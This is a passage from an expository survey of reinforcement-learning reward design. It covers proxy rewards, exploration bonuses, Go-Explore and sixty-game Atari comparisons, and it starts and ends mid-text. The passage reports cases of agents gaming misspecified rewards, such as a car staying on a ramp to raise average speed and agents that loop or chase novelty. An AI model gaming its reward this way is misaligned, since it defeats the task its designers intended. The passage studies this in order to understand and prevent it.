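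*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition closer to what designers worry about. It requires the proxy and the true reward to be correlated under a base policy, such as typical human driving. Reward hacking occurs if a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this definition and describes it as less strict than the earlier one. A robot that perfects the attic-and-bedroom proxy isn't hacking if the base policy cleans each room half the time, since the robot cleans at least two rooms, which is more than the base policy cleans on average. The agent that loops forever five steps from its goal is hacking, because even a base policy of wandering at random would sometimes reach the goal.

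### What happens as agents become more capable

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether better agents exploit flawed rewards more. They used four simulated environments: road traffic with some self-driving cars, COVID social distancing rules, insulin dosing for a diabetic patient, and the Atari flying game Riverraid. They wrote nine proxy rewards, each with a deliberate fault, trained agents on them and measured the true reward separately. Their main experiment varied the size of the agents' neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment.

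| Environment | Fault in the proxy | Did true reward fall? | Was the drop sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for changing lanes too small | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed counts only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Too little weight on health | No | No |
| COVID | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
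| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Blood glucose | Health risk replaces cost | Yes | No |

The sudden drops came from changes in behaviour. In one traffic simulation, a self-driving car has to join a highway from a ramp. The true reward depends on how long everyone's journey takes, while the proxy depends on average speed. Agents with small networks merged, which slowed the other cars a little, but agents with larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. Suppose 20 cars are driving at 22 metres per second and would slow to 20 to let another in. If the car merges at that speed, the average is 20. If it stays on the ramp, the average is 20 × 22/21, or about 21, but its passengers never finish their journey.

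Pan and colleagues call such changes phase transitions. A designer who tested the average-speed reward only on small networks would have seen cars merging normally and had no reason to expect a larger one to behave differently.

Other kinds of capability, each tested in a single environment, had similar effects. When traffic agents could control acceleration more precisely, the proxy reward stayed about the same but the true reward fell. More testing for infections gave the COVID agents better information and slightly lowered the true reward. In Riverraid, longer training first raised both rewards, then raised the proxy while lowering the true reward. The proxy there gave smooth movement the wrong weight, a fault that did no harm when only the size of the network varied.

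Pan and colleagues also checked whether the proxies were simply poor stand-ins for the true rewards. In most cases the two were strongly and positively correlated, even among runs of a trained agent. Only the average-speed proxy was negatively correlated with the true reward. A designer therefore cannot rule out hacking by checking that the two rewards are correlated.

Some of the five failures are more convincing than others. The larger glucose agents reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar, which the proxy rewarded, but used more insulin. The researchers counted this as a failure because they assumed a patient who wants the lowest expected cost, including hospital visits. A patient who cared mainly about health would have called it a success. The COVID agents kept both infections and restrictions low by acting early, and failed only because it was politically damaging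 to introduce restrictions before the public could see the need for them. The car on the ramp is a clearer failure, since nobody would want it to stay there.

The researchers also tested three detectors meant to catch bad policies automatically by comparing an agent's choices with a trusted agent's. They ran the detectors on five collections of policies from the traffic and COVID environments. Each detector scored below 60% on at least one collection, on a scale where guessing scores 50%.

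### How far the danger extends

Pan and colleagues compared good rewards with faulty ones, not sparse rewards with dense ones. Their results are still relevant to dense rewards, because each added term requires the designer to choose another quantity and set another weight. Among their nine proxies, three of the four that measured the wrong quantities lowered true reward, compared with one of the four that measured the right quantities in the wrong proportions. This sample is too small to establish a general rule, but it is a reason to check what each term measures before adjusting its weight. For example, no sensible weight would have made turning the Lego brick over the same as lifting it.

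Collections of anecdotes can't show how often dense rewards fail, because people tell stories about the agents that do something unexpected. Booth and colleagues' experiment comes closer to measuring a rate, and about half the experts in it wrote a faulty reward for the hunger-and-thirst grid. The hand-written rewards for the ManiSkill tabletop tasks did much better. The researchers measured success separately from the reward, so agents that merely collected the extra reward terms would not have counted as successful. The ManiSkill designers had published their rewards for others to use, while Booth and colleagues' experts were working on an unfamiliar problem.

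The evidence therefore supports a warning only about added rewards that the agent can collect repeatedly or by an easier route than the designer intended. The risk grows with the agent's planning horizon and its ability to find such routes, so a reward that has worked for one agent needs checking again for a more capable one.

Evaluating agents on a sparse measure of success, even when they train on a dense reward, would catch many of these failures. Counting finished races would have revealed the boat's failure, and counting recovered amulets would have revealed that of the NetHack agents. But counting victories would not have revealed that the StarCraft agents were running off the battlefield, because the game's own computer player was winning the battles for them. Foerster's team discovered the problem only when they watched the agents.

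## The case for exploration bonuses

A test of success is usually much easier to write than a good dense reward, and harder to get wrong. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a household robot that has to find a coffee machine. A reward for reaching the machine is easy to specify. Rewarding the robot for reducing its straight-line distance to the machine gives it more feedback, but may lead it into a dead end. The difference in difficulty is greater for tasks with several stages. The dense reward for stacking a block had five terms, and a success test would need only the last of them.

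A success test does nothing to help the agent reach its first success, so exploration bonuses supply that help separately. The agent maximises the return from

r + λb

where r is the task reward, b is the bonus and λ is the bonus coefficient. The bonus depends only on what the agent has seen, predicted or learned, or on what its actions can change, so a designer can use the same formula in a maze, a video game or a robot simulator. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, argue that writing a dense reward by hand for every environment does not scale. In a small test of the alternative, they added a curiosity bonus to five Atari games with sparse rewards, using λ = 0.01 throughout and no tuning, and scores improved in four of them. Some adjustment may still be necessary, because the right λ depends on the size of the task reward, as Savinov,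 Raichuk and colleagues (2018) note in *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability*.

### Counting visits

The simplest bonus rewards the agent for going where it has seldom been:

b = 1/√N(s)

Here N(s) is the number of times the agent has visited state s, including the present visit. The bonus is 1 on the first visit, 0.1 on the hundredth and 0.01 on the ten-thousandth. The uncertainty in an average of N samples also shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so the bonus tracks how wrong the agent's estimates for that state could still be. A bonus of 1/N would fall to 0.01 by the hundredth visit. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) cites a proof by Kolter and Ng that no bonus that shrinks this fast can guarantee efficient learning of a near-optimal policy, because the agent may stop exploring too early.

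Plain counts are useless when the agent sees images. If one car on the screen has moved by a pixel, the screen is a new state, so nearly every state has a count of 1 and looks equally novel. Bellemare and colleagues replaced the count with a pseudo-count, which they calculate from a model that assigns a probability to each possible screen. Let ρ be the probability of the current screen before the model has trained on it, and ρ′ the probability after the model has trained on it once. If the model were simply keeping a tally, with N̂ sightings of this screen out of n̂ in total, the two probabilities would be N̂/n̂ and (N̂ + 1)/(n̂ + 1). Solving for N̂ gives

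N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ)

If seeing a screen raises the probability the model assigns to it from 0.02 to 0.03, the pseudo-count is 1.94, as if the agent had seen the screen about twice. If the probability rises only to 0.0201, the pseudo-count is 196. The bonus 1/√N̂ therefore approaches zero as further sightings stop changing the model. Because the model treats similar screens alike, seeing one also raises the pseudo-counts of the others. Bellemare and colleagues tested this on Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. The pseudo-count was almost zero the first time the chicken got across, and it rose with later crossings even though the cars were in different places each time.

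### Rewarding surprise

An agent can also predict what will happen next and receive a bonus for being wrong. Predicting every pixel works badly, because an agent looking at leaves in a breeze would always be wrong about them and would go on finding them interesting. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, dealt with this in two steps. They first trained a network to look at two consecutive screens and work out which action the agent had taken between them. The features φ(s) that this network extracts from a screen have no reason to describe the leaves, which reveal nothing about the action. A second network then uses φ(s) and the action to predict the features of the next screen, and the bonus is the size of its error:

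b = (η/2) × ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

The hat marks the prediction, and η scales the bonus. The bonus rewards the agent for actions whose consequences it can't yet predict. It falls to zero once the predictions are exact, which never happens if the features describe random consequences (the noisy-TV problem).

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, avoided predicting the future at all. They gave one neural network, f, random weights and never trained it. They then trained a second network, f̂, to reproduce the first one's output on the screens that the agent visited, with the bonus

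b = ‖f̂(s′) − f(s′)‖²

The output of f is arbitrary, but f always produces the same output for the same screen, so chance events in the game don't make the prediction problem random. The prediction error is small for screens like those f̂ has trained on and large for unfamiliar ones, and it falls towards zero as the agent sees more screens of the same kind.

The bonus for places the agent had never visited would disappear if f̂ learned to copy f everywhere. Burda and colleagues checked for this with pictures of handwritten digits. They trained f̂ on a mixture of zeros and one other digit, and the error on new pictures of the other digit fell only as its share of the training pictures grew. Ordinary training evidently didn't produce a perfect copy, although a digit is much simpler than a video game.

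### Novelty within an episode

The bonuses described so far fade over the agent's whole training. An agent that has to cross ten familiar rooms to reach an unfamiliar one eventually earns almost nothing for the crossing. Lifelong novelty is also a poor guide when the environment generates a new maze for every episode, because the agent needs to know which corridors it has already tried in the current maze. Episodic bonuses reset at the start of each episode.

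Savinov and colleagues defined novelty by distance in steps. They trained a network to judge whether an agent could get from one observation to another within k steps. During an episode, the agent keeps a memory of earlier observations and compares the current one with all of them. The result is a score C, close to 1 if the current observation is within easy reach of something in memory and close to 0 if it is not. The bonus is

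b = β − C

where β is 1 for episodes of varying length, so the bonus is zero in places that the agent could easily have reached from where it has been. (For episodes of fixed length they used β = 0.5, which makes the bonus negative in such places.) The agent stores an observation only if its bonus exceeds a threshold. If it stored all of them, the previous observation would always be one step away and nothing would ever count as novel. In randomly generated mazes with very sparse rewards, agents with this bonus reached the goal at least twice as often as agents with Pathak and colleagues' bonus.

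Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, compare two later episodic bonuses. The first, E3B, describes each observation by a list of features φ and asks whether the episode has already covered that combination:

b = φᵀM⁻¹φ, with M = κI + Σφᵢφᵢᵀ

The sum runs over the earlier observations in the episode, I is the identity matrix and κ is a small constant. If each place in a grid had its own feature, equal to 1 there and 0 elsewhere, the bonus after n earlier visits would be 1/(n + κ). This is close to a bonus based on the inverse of a visit count that resets each episode.

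The second, NovelD, rewards the agent for moving from familiar ground to less familiar ground:

b = max(w(s′) − αw(s), 0) on the first visit to s′ in an episode, and 0 on later visits

Here w is the error from random network distillation and α is a constant. The NovelD bonus is zero whenever the agent revisits a state within an episode, and it shrinks in every state as w shrinks.

### Rewarding information and control

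A coin toss remains unpredictable however many tosses the agent has watched, but an agent that knows the coin is fair learns nothing from another toss. Bonuses for information gain use this difference. Write θ for the unknown quantities in the agent's model of its environment and H for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The bonus is the uncertainty about θ before a step minus the uncertainty after it:

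b = H[p(θ)] − H[p(θ | s, a, s′)]

If a lever either always opens a door or never does, and the agent considers both equally likely, a bonus based on information gain is 1 bit for the first pull and zero for every later pull. The bonus for tossing a coin the agent knows is fair is always zero. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025) proves that such bonuses converge to zero once the agent is sufficiently certain how its environment works.

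Learning progress is a simpler measure of the same kind. The bonus is eₙ − eₙ₊₁, where eₙ is the agent's prediction error before it learns from an observation and eₙ₊₁ is the error afterwards. If the error drops from 0.5 to 0.3, the bonus is 0.2. The bonus is zero if the agent predicts perfectly or if its predictions are bad and can't improve.

Learning progress and information gain are hard to compute. In 2017, Pathak and colleagues knew of no practical way to measure learning progress. Computing information gain exactly requires a probability distribution over every model the agent considers possible. Caron and colleagues approximate it, for example with an ensemble of neural networks.

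Information gain can also disappear too soon. Bellemare and colleagues show that, for a suitable model of the screens, it is at most log(ρ′/ρ), which is at most 1/N̂. For the screen whose probability rose from 0.02 to 0.03, the logarithm is 0.41, 1/N̂ is 0.52 and the count bonus 1/√N̂ is 0.72. Kolter and Ng's objection to bonuses of 1/N therefore applies to an agent that pursues only immediate information gain. An agent that plans ahead can avoid this problem by taking steps that teach it nothing now but lead to places where it will learn a lot. Caron and colleagues combine their bonus with such planning and report much better results in environments with sparse rewards than the other methods they tested.

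Empowerment differs from all of these because it doesn't measure novelty. It is the greatest amount of information that the agent's choice of action can carry about the state that follows:

b = max I(a; s′ | s), taken over all ways of choosing a

In the middle of an empty grid, moving in four directions leads to four different places, so empowerment is log₂4, or 2 bits. In a corner, two of the moves leave the agent where it is, so there are three possible outcomes and empowerment is 1.58 bits. In a locked one-square cell, every action has the same result and empowerment is zero. The bonus rewards keeping options open, often over several steps, and it doesn't fade with experience. An agent that maximised it one step ahead could stay in the middle of the grid for ever.

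### Montezuma's Revenge

The Atari game Montezuma's Revenge became the best-known test of exploration bonuses. Its first level has 24 rooms full of traps. To leave the first room, the player must climb ladders, dodge a creature, pick up a key and go back to open a door. Most agents before 2016 scored close to zero.

Bellemare and colleagues trained one agent with the pseudo-count bonus and one without. After 50 million frames, the agent with the bonus had seen 15 rooms and the other had seen two. After 100 million frames, the agent with the bonus averaged 3,439 points, and one of its runs consistently scored 6,600. These results depended heavily on the learning algorithm. When they combined the bonus with A3C instead, the average was 1,127 points after 200 million frames, and only 143 if training treated each lost life as the end of an episode.

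Random network distillation raised the average score to 8,152, compared with 4,753 for human players. Its best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms. However, most of these experiments used nearly two billion frames, about 20 times the 100 million that Bellemare and colleagues used. Burda and colleagues added their bonus to PPO, a widely used algorithm that scored 2,497 without it. They also report that an agent acting at random finds the first key once every few hundred thousand steps. So in this game, the bonus roughly tripled the score of an agent that could already find some rewards by chance.

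Even with the bonus, the agent also failed to solve the whole level reliably. The level has four keys and six doors, and each key opens any door but works only once. The agent needs two keys for the last two doors, so it has to leave two easier doors shut and forgo the immediate reward for opening them. Burda and colleagues found that their bonus gave the agent too little incentive to save its keys. They conclude that the bonus is adequate for short-term decisions, such as whether to touch an object, but not for coordinating decisions over a long period.

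### Learning from curiosity alone

If exploration bonuses are useful in general, an agent trained on a bonus alone, without any task reward, should still learn something worthwhile. Pathak and colleagues trained such an agent on the first level of Super Mario Bros. It got through more than 30% of the level and learned to kill or dodge enemies, although it gained nothing by surviving except the chance to see more of the game.

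In a large-scale study, Burda and colleagues extended the experiment to 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. They removed both the task reward and the signal that an episode had ended, because the end-of-episode signal can reveal the task. In Breakout, for example, an agent that receives a reward of 1 for every step it stays alive will score well even if it gets no reward for points. Trained only on prediction-error bonuses, their agents outscored a random agent in 70% to 75% of the Atari games, depending on the features used. A Mario agent trained on 2,048 parallel copies of the game discovered 11 levels. When curious agents played both sides of two-player Pong, the rallies became so long that the Atari emulator malfunctioned.

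Outscoring a random agent is a low bar, and most of these environments are games that people designed to be interesting. In Breakout, the pattern of remaining bricks grows more complicated the longer the player keeps hitting them, while losing resets the wall to a pattern the agent has seen many times. This gives a curious agent a reason to keep the ball in play. Montezuma's Revenge similarly hides new rooms behind doors that need keys, and Burda and colleagues' other agents, trained only with the random network distillation bonus, found more than half the rooms and collected points as they went. The large-scale study suggests that game designers lay out a series of novelties for human players and that curious agents follow it, but warehouses and kitchens have no such series.

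The evidence is stronger for combining curiosity with a success test. In a nine-room maze from the game Doom, Pathak and colleagues gave the agent a reward of 1 for finding a vest and 0 otherwise. When the agent started 270 steps away by the shortest route, A3C alone never learned to find the vest, while A3C with their curiosity bonus did so every time. From 350 steps away, the agent with the bonus achieved a perfect score in two of three runs. When they replaced the bonus with random numbers, no agent reached the vest, so the improvement did not come simply from receiving more reward. The large-scale study repeated the comparison in another nine-room maze, where PPO never found the goal without curiosity but typically learned to reach it on every attempt with curiosity.

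Skills learned from curiosity can also carry over to new levels. Pathak and colleagues took the agent trained on Mario's first level and ran it on the third without further training. It covered an average distance of 319, compared with 42 for an agent trained from scratch on the third level for more than three times as long. Further training on curiosity reduced the first agent's distance to 98. It had reached an obstacle it couldn't pass, and once everything before the obstacle became predictable, it received almost no reward and its policy slowly deteriorated. A bonus that falls to zero can therefore harm the policy if no task reward replaces it.

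### Returning before exploring

Ecoffet and colleagues attribute the failures of earlier methods to two problems. One is detachment, in which the agent loses track of promising places. For example, an agent may use up the bonus in the first half of one corridor, switch to another, and later have no incentive to walk back through the first half and continue. The other is derailment, in which exploratory actions prevent the agent from returning to a place it has reached before. If any wrong step is fatal, an agent that makes a wrong step 5% of the time completes a 100-step route on only 0.6% of attempts.

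Their method, Go-Explore, remembers places and returns to them before exploring. It works as follows:

1. It groups similar states into cells and keeps an archive of every cell reached so far, with the best route to each.
2. It picks a cell, favouring promising ones, and returns to it directly by restoring a saved state of the simulator.
3. It explores from there, for up to 100 random actions in Atari games.
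4. It adds any new cells to the archive, and replaces a stored route if it has found a better one.

The routes are fixed lists of actions, so they fail if anything in the game changes. A second phase therefore uses the best routes as demonstrations to train a policy that works despite random disturbances. In this version, novelty determines where the search goes but is never part of the reward.

The table gives average scores on six Atari games that are hard to explore. Go-Explore's cells are shrunken grey copies of the screen, which require no knowledge of the game.

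| Game | PPO, no bonus | Random network distillation | Go-Explore | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,906 | 7,588 | 3,351 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 8,152 | 43,791 | 4,753 |
| Pitfall | 0 | −3 | 6,954 | 6,464 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 8,666 | 95,756 | 69,571 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,282 | 19,671 | 12,327 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,859 | 2,281 | 1,188 |

Random network distillation made a large difference in three of the six games, while Go-Explore beat the average human in all six. The comparison is not entirely even, because Go-Explore could jump back to any saved state, while the other agents had to start again after each game. Ecoffet and colleagues also built a version that returns to earlier states by following a learned policy. It averaged 97,728 points on Montezuma's Revenge and 20,093 on Pitfall, but its cells were based on the agent's room and position, features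 the researchers had chosen for those games.

A robotics experiment in the same paper is perhaps the best evidence for a plain success test. A simulated arm had to pick up an object and put it on a specified one of four shelves, two of which were behind latched doors, and it earned a reward only for doing so. PPO found no reward in a billion frames. Neither did an agent with a count-based bonus, although it used the same cells as Go-Explore and 50 times as many frames as Go-Explore's search. It received a bonus for touching the object but never learned to grasp it reliably. Go-Explore found successful routes for all four shelves, and the policies trained on them succeeded in 99% of trials.

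Ecoffet and colleagues did use knowledge of the task to design the cells, which recorded the position of the gripper, whether it was touching or grasping the object, whether the object was on the target shelf, and the positions of any door and latch. A hand-written dense reward would use much the same list. But they didn't have to weigh these items against each other, and a badly chosen item could only have slowed the search, since the reward still depended only on whether the object was on the target shelf.

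### Bonuses, memory and the task reward

Researchers usually test bonuses with one kind of neural network and one task reward, but Malegaonkar and colleagues varied both. They trained six kinds of agent, five with different types of memory and one with none, on three small tasks in which the agent can't see everything it needs to know. They compared training with no bonus, with E3B and with NovelD, using λ = 0.03 for both bonuses and ten runs per combination.

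The effect of the bonus depended on how the agent had to obtain the information. In one task, the agent has to find an invisible path across a grid, and each step off the path sends it back to the start. With E3B, the success rate rose from 17% to 63% for an agent with GatedDeltaNet, a recent memory design, but only from 14% to 18% for one with GRU, an older design. It fell from 6% to zero for the agent without memory. Exploring reveals where the path runs, but this helps only an agent that remembers it. In another task, the agent has to look for an object near the start and use it later to choose between two turnings. Without a bonus, three of the designs, including GRU, did no better than guessing, and E3B improved their success rates by 42 to 48 percentage points. In the last task, the agent receives ten symbols and has to repeat them in reverse. It has nothing to look for, and neither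 bonus changed any success rate by more than 8 points.

They also changed the task reward on the invisible path. The results for RetNet, another recent memory design, show how much this mattered:

| Task reward | No bonus | E3B | NovelD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for success only | 16% | 56% | 53% |
| Success, minus a small cost for each step off the path | 0% | 55% | 57% |
| Success, plus 0.1 for each step of progress along the path | 75% | 61% | 78% |
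| Success, plus tiny rewards for re-entering known squares | 7% | 55% | 53% |

The small penalty didn't change the best policy, but without a bonus it stopped every kind of agent from finding the path. Both bonuses overcame it in all the agents with memory. The last two rewards were equally dense, so frequency can't explain their different effects. The reward for known squares gave the agent no information about the path, and the bonuses remained as useful as before. The reward for progress indicated exactly what the agent had to remember, and RetNet did better with it alone than with a success-only reward plus either bonus. Adding E3B to the progress reward lowered RetNet's success rate by 14 points, because a novelty reward at every step competed with a task reward that was already guiding the agent well.

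## How exploration bonuses pull agents away from the task

An agent with an exploration bonus maximises the sum of the task reward and the bonus, so it will give up task reward whenever it can get a larger bonus elsewhere. Most bonuses shrink as the agent gains experience, which reduces the conflict. The conflict lasts longer if something random keeps the bonus high, if the rarest events are dangerous, or if there is much more to explore than the task requires.

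### The noisy television

Suppose a maze contains a television showing static, and the agent receives a bonus for failing to predict the next image. It soon learns to predict the corridors but never the static. If the static earns a bonus of 1 per step, with a bonus weight of λ = 0.01 and a discount factor of γ = 0.99, watching it forever returns 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1. Walking to a goal 50 steps away that is worth 1 and ends the episode returns 0.99⁴⁹, or about 0.61. The agent does better by staying in front of the television, even though λ is small.

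The noisy-TV problem arises because a bonus for prediction error rewards the agent whatever caused the error, and novelty is only one possible cause. Burda and colleagues list four: the agent has seen few similar examples (novelty), the outcome is random, the predictor lacks the information or complexity it needs, or training has failed to find the best predictor.

This can happen in games without a television. In one experiment, Burda and colleagues replaced random network distillation with a bonus for errors in predicting the next screen, and left the rest of their method unchanged. Their version of Montezuma's Revenge sometimes repeated the agent's previous action instead of the one it chose, a common way of making Atari games less predictable. At the edge of a room, the agent therefore couldn't know whether one more step would take it into the next room, and the two possible screens looked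 quite different. It learned to go back and forth between two rooms. Its average score was 400, compared with 8,152 for random network distillation and 2,497 for PPO without any bonus. Similar behaviour appeared in Private Eye and Pitfall.

### Rewarding learning progress

An agent can't get better at predicting static, so a bonus for improvement gives it no reason to keep watching. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, built such a bonus from two neural networks. The first predicts the next observation from the current one and the action. The second, the error model, estimates how large the first network's error would have been before its latest update. The bonus is

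b = g − log e

where e is the first network's mean squared error now and g is the error model's estimate of the logarithm of the earlier error. If the error was about 0.08 before the update and is 0.04 after it, the bonus is log 2, or 0.69. For static, the error stays around 0.08 and the bonus averages zero.

A simpler design would keep a copy of the old network and compare its error with the current network's error on the same observation. Hou and colleagues prove that a comparison with a single earlier version can be negative even when the agent has learned something, and that comparing with an average avoids this. They also prove that, in theory, their bonus is at least a fixed multiple of the information gained and is zero only when the agent has gained none. These results don't rule out a larger bonus for a smaller gain, although they call the bonus a monotone indicator of information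 gain. The proofs also assume independent Gaussian noise.

In a first test, one transition always led from a picture of a handwritten 0 to the same picture, and another led from a 1 to a random picture of another digit. The learning-progress bonus fell to zero for both transitions after about 150 steps. AMA, an earlier method that estimates how random an outcome is and subtracts this from the prediction error, took about 400 steps to do the same and gave the random transition a larger bonus in the meantime. EDT, an episodic bonus based on the number of steps between two observations, gave the random transition a larger bonus throughout.

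Hou and colleagues then measured how much of an environment each bonus led the agent to explore. One environment was MountainCar, a simulated car in a valley. They divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 bins and replaced the usual rewards with three in random places. In the noisy version, the agent could take an extra action that froze the car and replaced the observation with random numbers.

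| Bonus | Bins visited, no noise | Bins visited, with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement among several predictors | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| EDT | 82.2% | 53.5% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| AMA | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| Pathak and colleagues' curiosity | 90.9% | 12.8% |

The noise harmed learning progress least, but without noise four of the six other methods explored more (the table omits one of them). The lead learning progress had with noise is also uncertain, since each figure averages only five runs and its runs had a standard deviation of about 15 points.

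Pathak and colleagues' curiosity bonus probably collapsed in this test because its features described the noise. Those features describe whatever helps to identify the agent's last action, and here the agent caused the noise itself, so a random observation was a sure sign that it had taken the extra action. Random network distillation avoids unpredictable targets, but it still rewards unfamiliar observations, and a source of noise can produce those endlessly.

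In a three-room maze with 2,176 places to visit and no task reward, the learning-progress agents reached an average of 1,348 places across one version without noise and two with it, 95 more than the next best method. Most of this lead came from the noisy versions, and EDT did slightly better in the version without noise. In a test on Atari games, idling replaced the screen with a random photograph. In Space Invaders, this noise reduced the learning-progress agent's score by 3.9%, while the score of the method that had done best without noise fell to zero.

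Rewarding learning progress stops the agent wasting time on what it can't learn, but the bonus still doesn't depend on whether the learning is useful for the task. If the television in the maze showed a long film on a loop instead of static, the agent could gradually learn to predict it and would earn a bonus for every improvement. It would also earn bonuses for learning to predict the wallpaper in a thousand rooms unrelated to the goal.

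### The alarm and the display

A bonus can also lead an agent away from information. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) sets aside the difficulty of learning and identifies the best policies under several standard bonuses.

The main example is a machine with an alarm that either rings once, after an unknown delay, or never rings. When the agent starts the machine, it must permanently choose one of two modes. If it inspects the machine, it learns whether the alarm will ever ring, but the display then stays off. If it plays, the display keeps running, but it learns nothing about the alarm. The display shows a digit that the agent picks with a button and a colour that depends on a coin toss. The agent knows from the start how the display works, and it can hear the alarm in both modes.

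Inspecting the machine gives the agent strictly more information than playing. An agent that has inspected it can toss a coin to reproduce anything the display would have shown, and it hears the alarm either way. If the agent plays instead, it can't recover the answer it skipped, because the alarm might still ring later however long it has been silent.

Three kinds of bonus nevertheless make playing the better choice:

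- **Counting visits.** After inspection, almost every observation is the same, so the bonuses over 100 steps add up to about 20. Playing spreads the observations over more categories and can earn about 30. Viteri and colleagues prove, for their version of the bonus, that every best policy plays if the agent counts rewards over 64 steps or more.
- **Surprise.** The first observation is equally surprising in both modes. After that, the coin toss supplies one bit of surprise every second step for as long as the display runs. Playing is best at every discount factor below 1.
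- **Empowerment.** The button controls the digit, which gives the agent one bit of influence over the display. With the display off, it has none.

If the agent discounts later rewards, a bonus for information gain favours inspecting over listening for the alarm, because the agent learns the answer at once by inspecting but only slowly by listening. Without discounting or a time limit, both methods yield two bits in total under the beliefs that Viteri and colleagues assume, so the bonus gives the agent no reason to inspect.

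The way a bonus measures learning also affects which behavior it rewards. Suppose an agent can either learn four fair coin tosses all at once, or learn three of them one at a time and never learn the fourth. Information gain is 4 bits for the first option and 3 bits for the second. Some researchers have proposed rewarding the total change in the probabilities that the agent assigns to the 16 possible outcomes. Learning all four tosses at once raises one probability from 1/16 to 1 and lowers the other fifteen from 1/16 to 0, a total change of 1.875. Learning the tosses one at a time produces a change of 1 for each toss, so the agent gets a larger bonus for learning three tosses this way than for learning all four at once.

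These results concern the best policies under each bonus and the information those policies collect. Viteri and colleagues don't claim that agents trained with these bonuses would perform badly, and an agent may come across useful evidence during training that its final policy would not seek out. The alarm machine example also includes no task, and an agent whose task had nothing to do with the alarm would lose nothing by playing with the display. The example does rule out the general claim that an agent will learn as much as it can by maximising novelty, surprise or control. Viteri and colleagues also construct a score that always rises when a policy collects strictly more information, but there is no general method for computing it.

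### Dancing with skulls

Burda and colleagues found that agents trained with random network distillation often kept returning to dangerous objects in Montezuma's Revenge once they were collecting all the task rewards they could reliably get. The agents jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. The researchers called this "dancing with skulls" and saw similar behavior in Pitfall.

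"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" suggests that dangerous situations in Montezuma's Revenge are hard for the agent to get into, so they stay rare in its experience and keep earning a bonus. In the paper's plot of the bonus over one long episode, four of the peaks match losing a life and eight match narrowly escaping an enemy, but only two match picking up an object. Rarity is a reasonable sign that the agent has something left to learn, but in a game full of traps the rarest events include many that a good player avoids.

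The way Burda and colleagues added up the bonus may have contributed. The return from the task reward stopped at the end of each game, as usual, but the return from the bonus continued into the next game, so an agent that died could still expect to collect novelty bonuses afterwards. If death ended the bonus, an agent might become too cautious to attempt a difficult jump towards an unexplored room, and in their tests the agents found more rooms when the bonus carried over. But carrying it over also meant that an agent lost less by dying. They did not carry over the task reward, because an agent could then repeatedly collect an easy reward near the start and die to restart the game.

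These agents probably lost few points by dancing, since they had already collected the rewards they knew how to get. The same preference could do much more harm to a robot whose rarest experiences are falls and collisions. Rewarding learning progress instead of surprise may not solve this, because an agent can also learn from a fall. Hou and colleagues tested their bonus in a small maze with deadly lava, where it did about as well as Pathak and colleagues' curiosity, which is a bonus for surprise, and much better than the other methods.

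### More exploration than the task needs

An exploration bonus can keep an agent from its task for a long time even if it fades everywhere and never rewards randomness or danger. Suppose each episode lasts 20 steps, and the agent already knows a 20-step route to a goal worth 1. It could instead spend those steps visiting 20 of the building's 1,000 side rooms, earning a count bonus of λ/√N for its Nth visit to each. At γ = 0.99, the route to the goal returns 0.83, while a tour of the side rooms returns about 18.2λ/√N if the agent has visited them equally often.

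With λ = 0.1, the tour is better for the first four visits to each room, or 200 episodes. With λ = 1, it is better for the first 485 visits, or about 24,000 episodes. Both figures ignore any bonus left on the familiar route. Unnecessary exploration grows roughly with the square of λ, so a seemingly modest error in λ can use up all the training episodes. But if λ is too small, the bonus may not get the agent to its first success.

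A bonus can also be too uniform to guide the agent, even though it still adds to the reward. *Incentivizing Exploration In Reinforcement Learning With Deep Predictive Models* (2015) tested prediction-error bonuses on 14 Atari games and found that they lowered the score in Q\*bert. The paper explains that the predictor couldn't adapt quickly to a dramatic change in the game, so almost every state received nearly the same bonus.

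### Sixty Atari games

Early successes on Montezuma's Revenge were hard to interpret because researchers often changed the learning algorithm and the length of training along with the bonus. Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues held both constant in *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (2021). They paired each of several bonuses with Rainbow, a strong learning algorithm. They trained each agent for 200 million frames and averaged five runs per game. They tuned each bonus on Montezuma's Revenge, as was customary, and then applied it to 60 Atari games.

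They compared the bonuses with ε-greedy exploration and with NoisyNets, which varies the agent's behaviour by adding adjustable noise to the weights of its neural network. Neither method changes the reward. The table shows average final scores. The first five games are among the seven that researchers had classed as hard-exploration games with sparse rewards.

| Game | ε-greedy | NoisyNets | Pseudo-count | Random network distillation | Pathak's curiosity |
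|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 780 | 2,435 | 5,028 | 5,199 | 2,796 |
| Gravitar | 1,999 | 1,338 | 1,442 | 1,246 | 1,333 |
| Private Eye | 26,039 | 4,340 | 5,277 | 19,422 | 26,364 |
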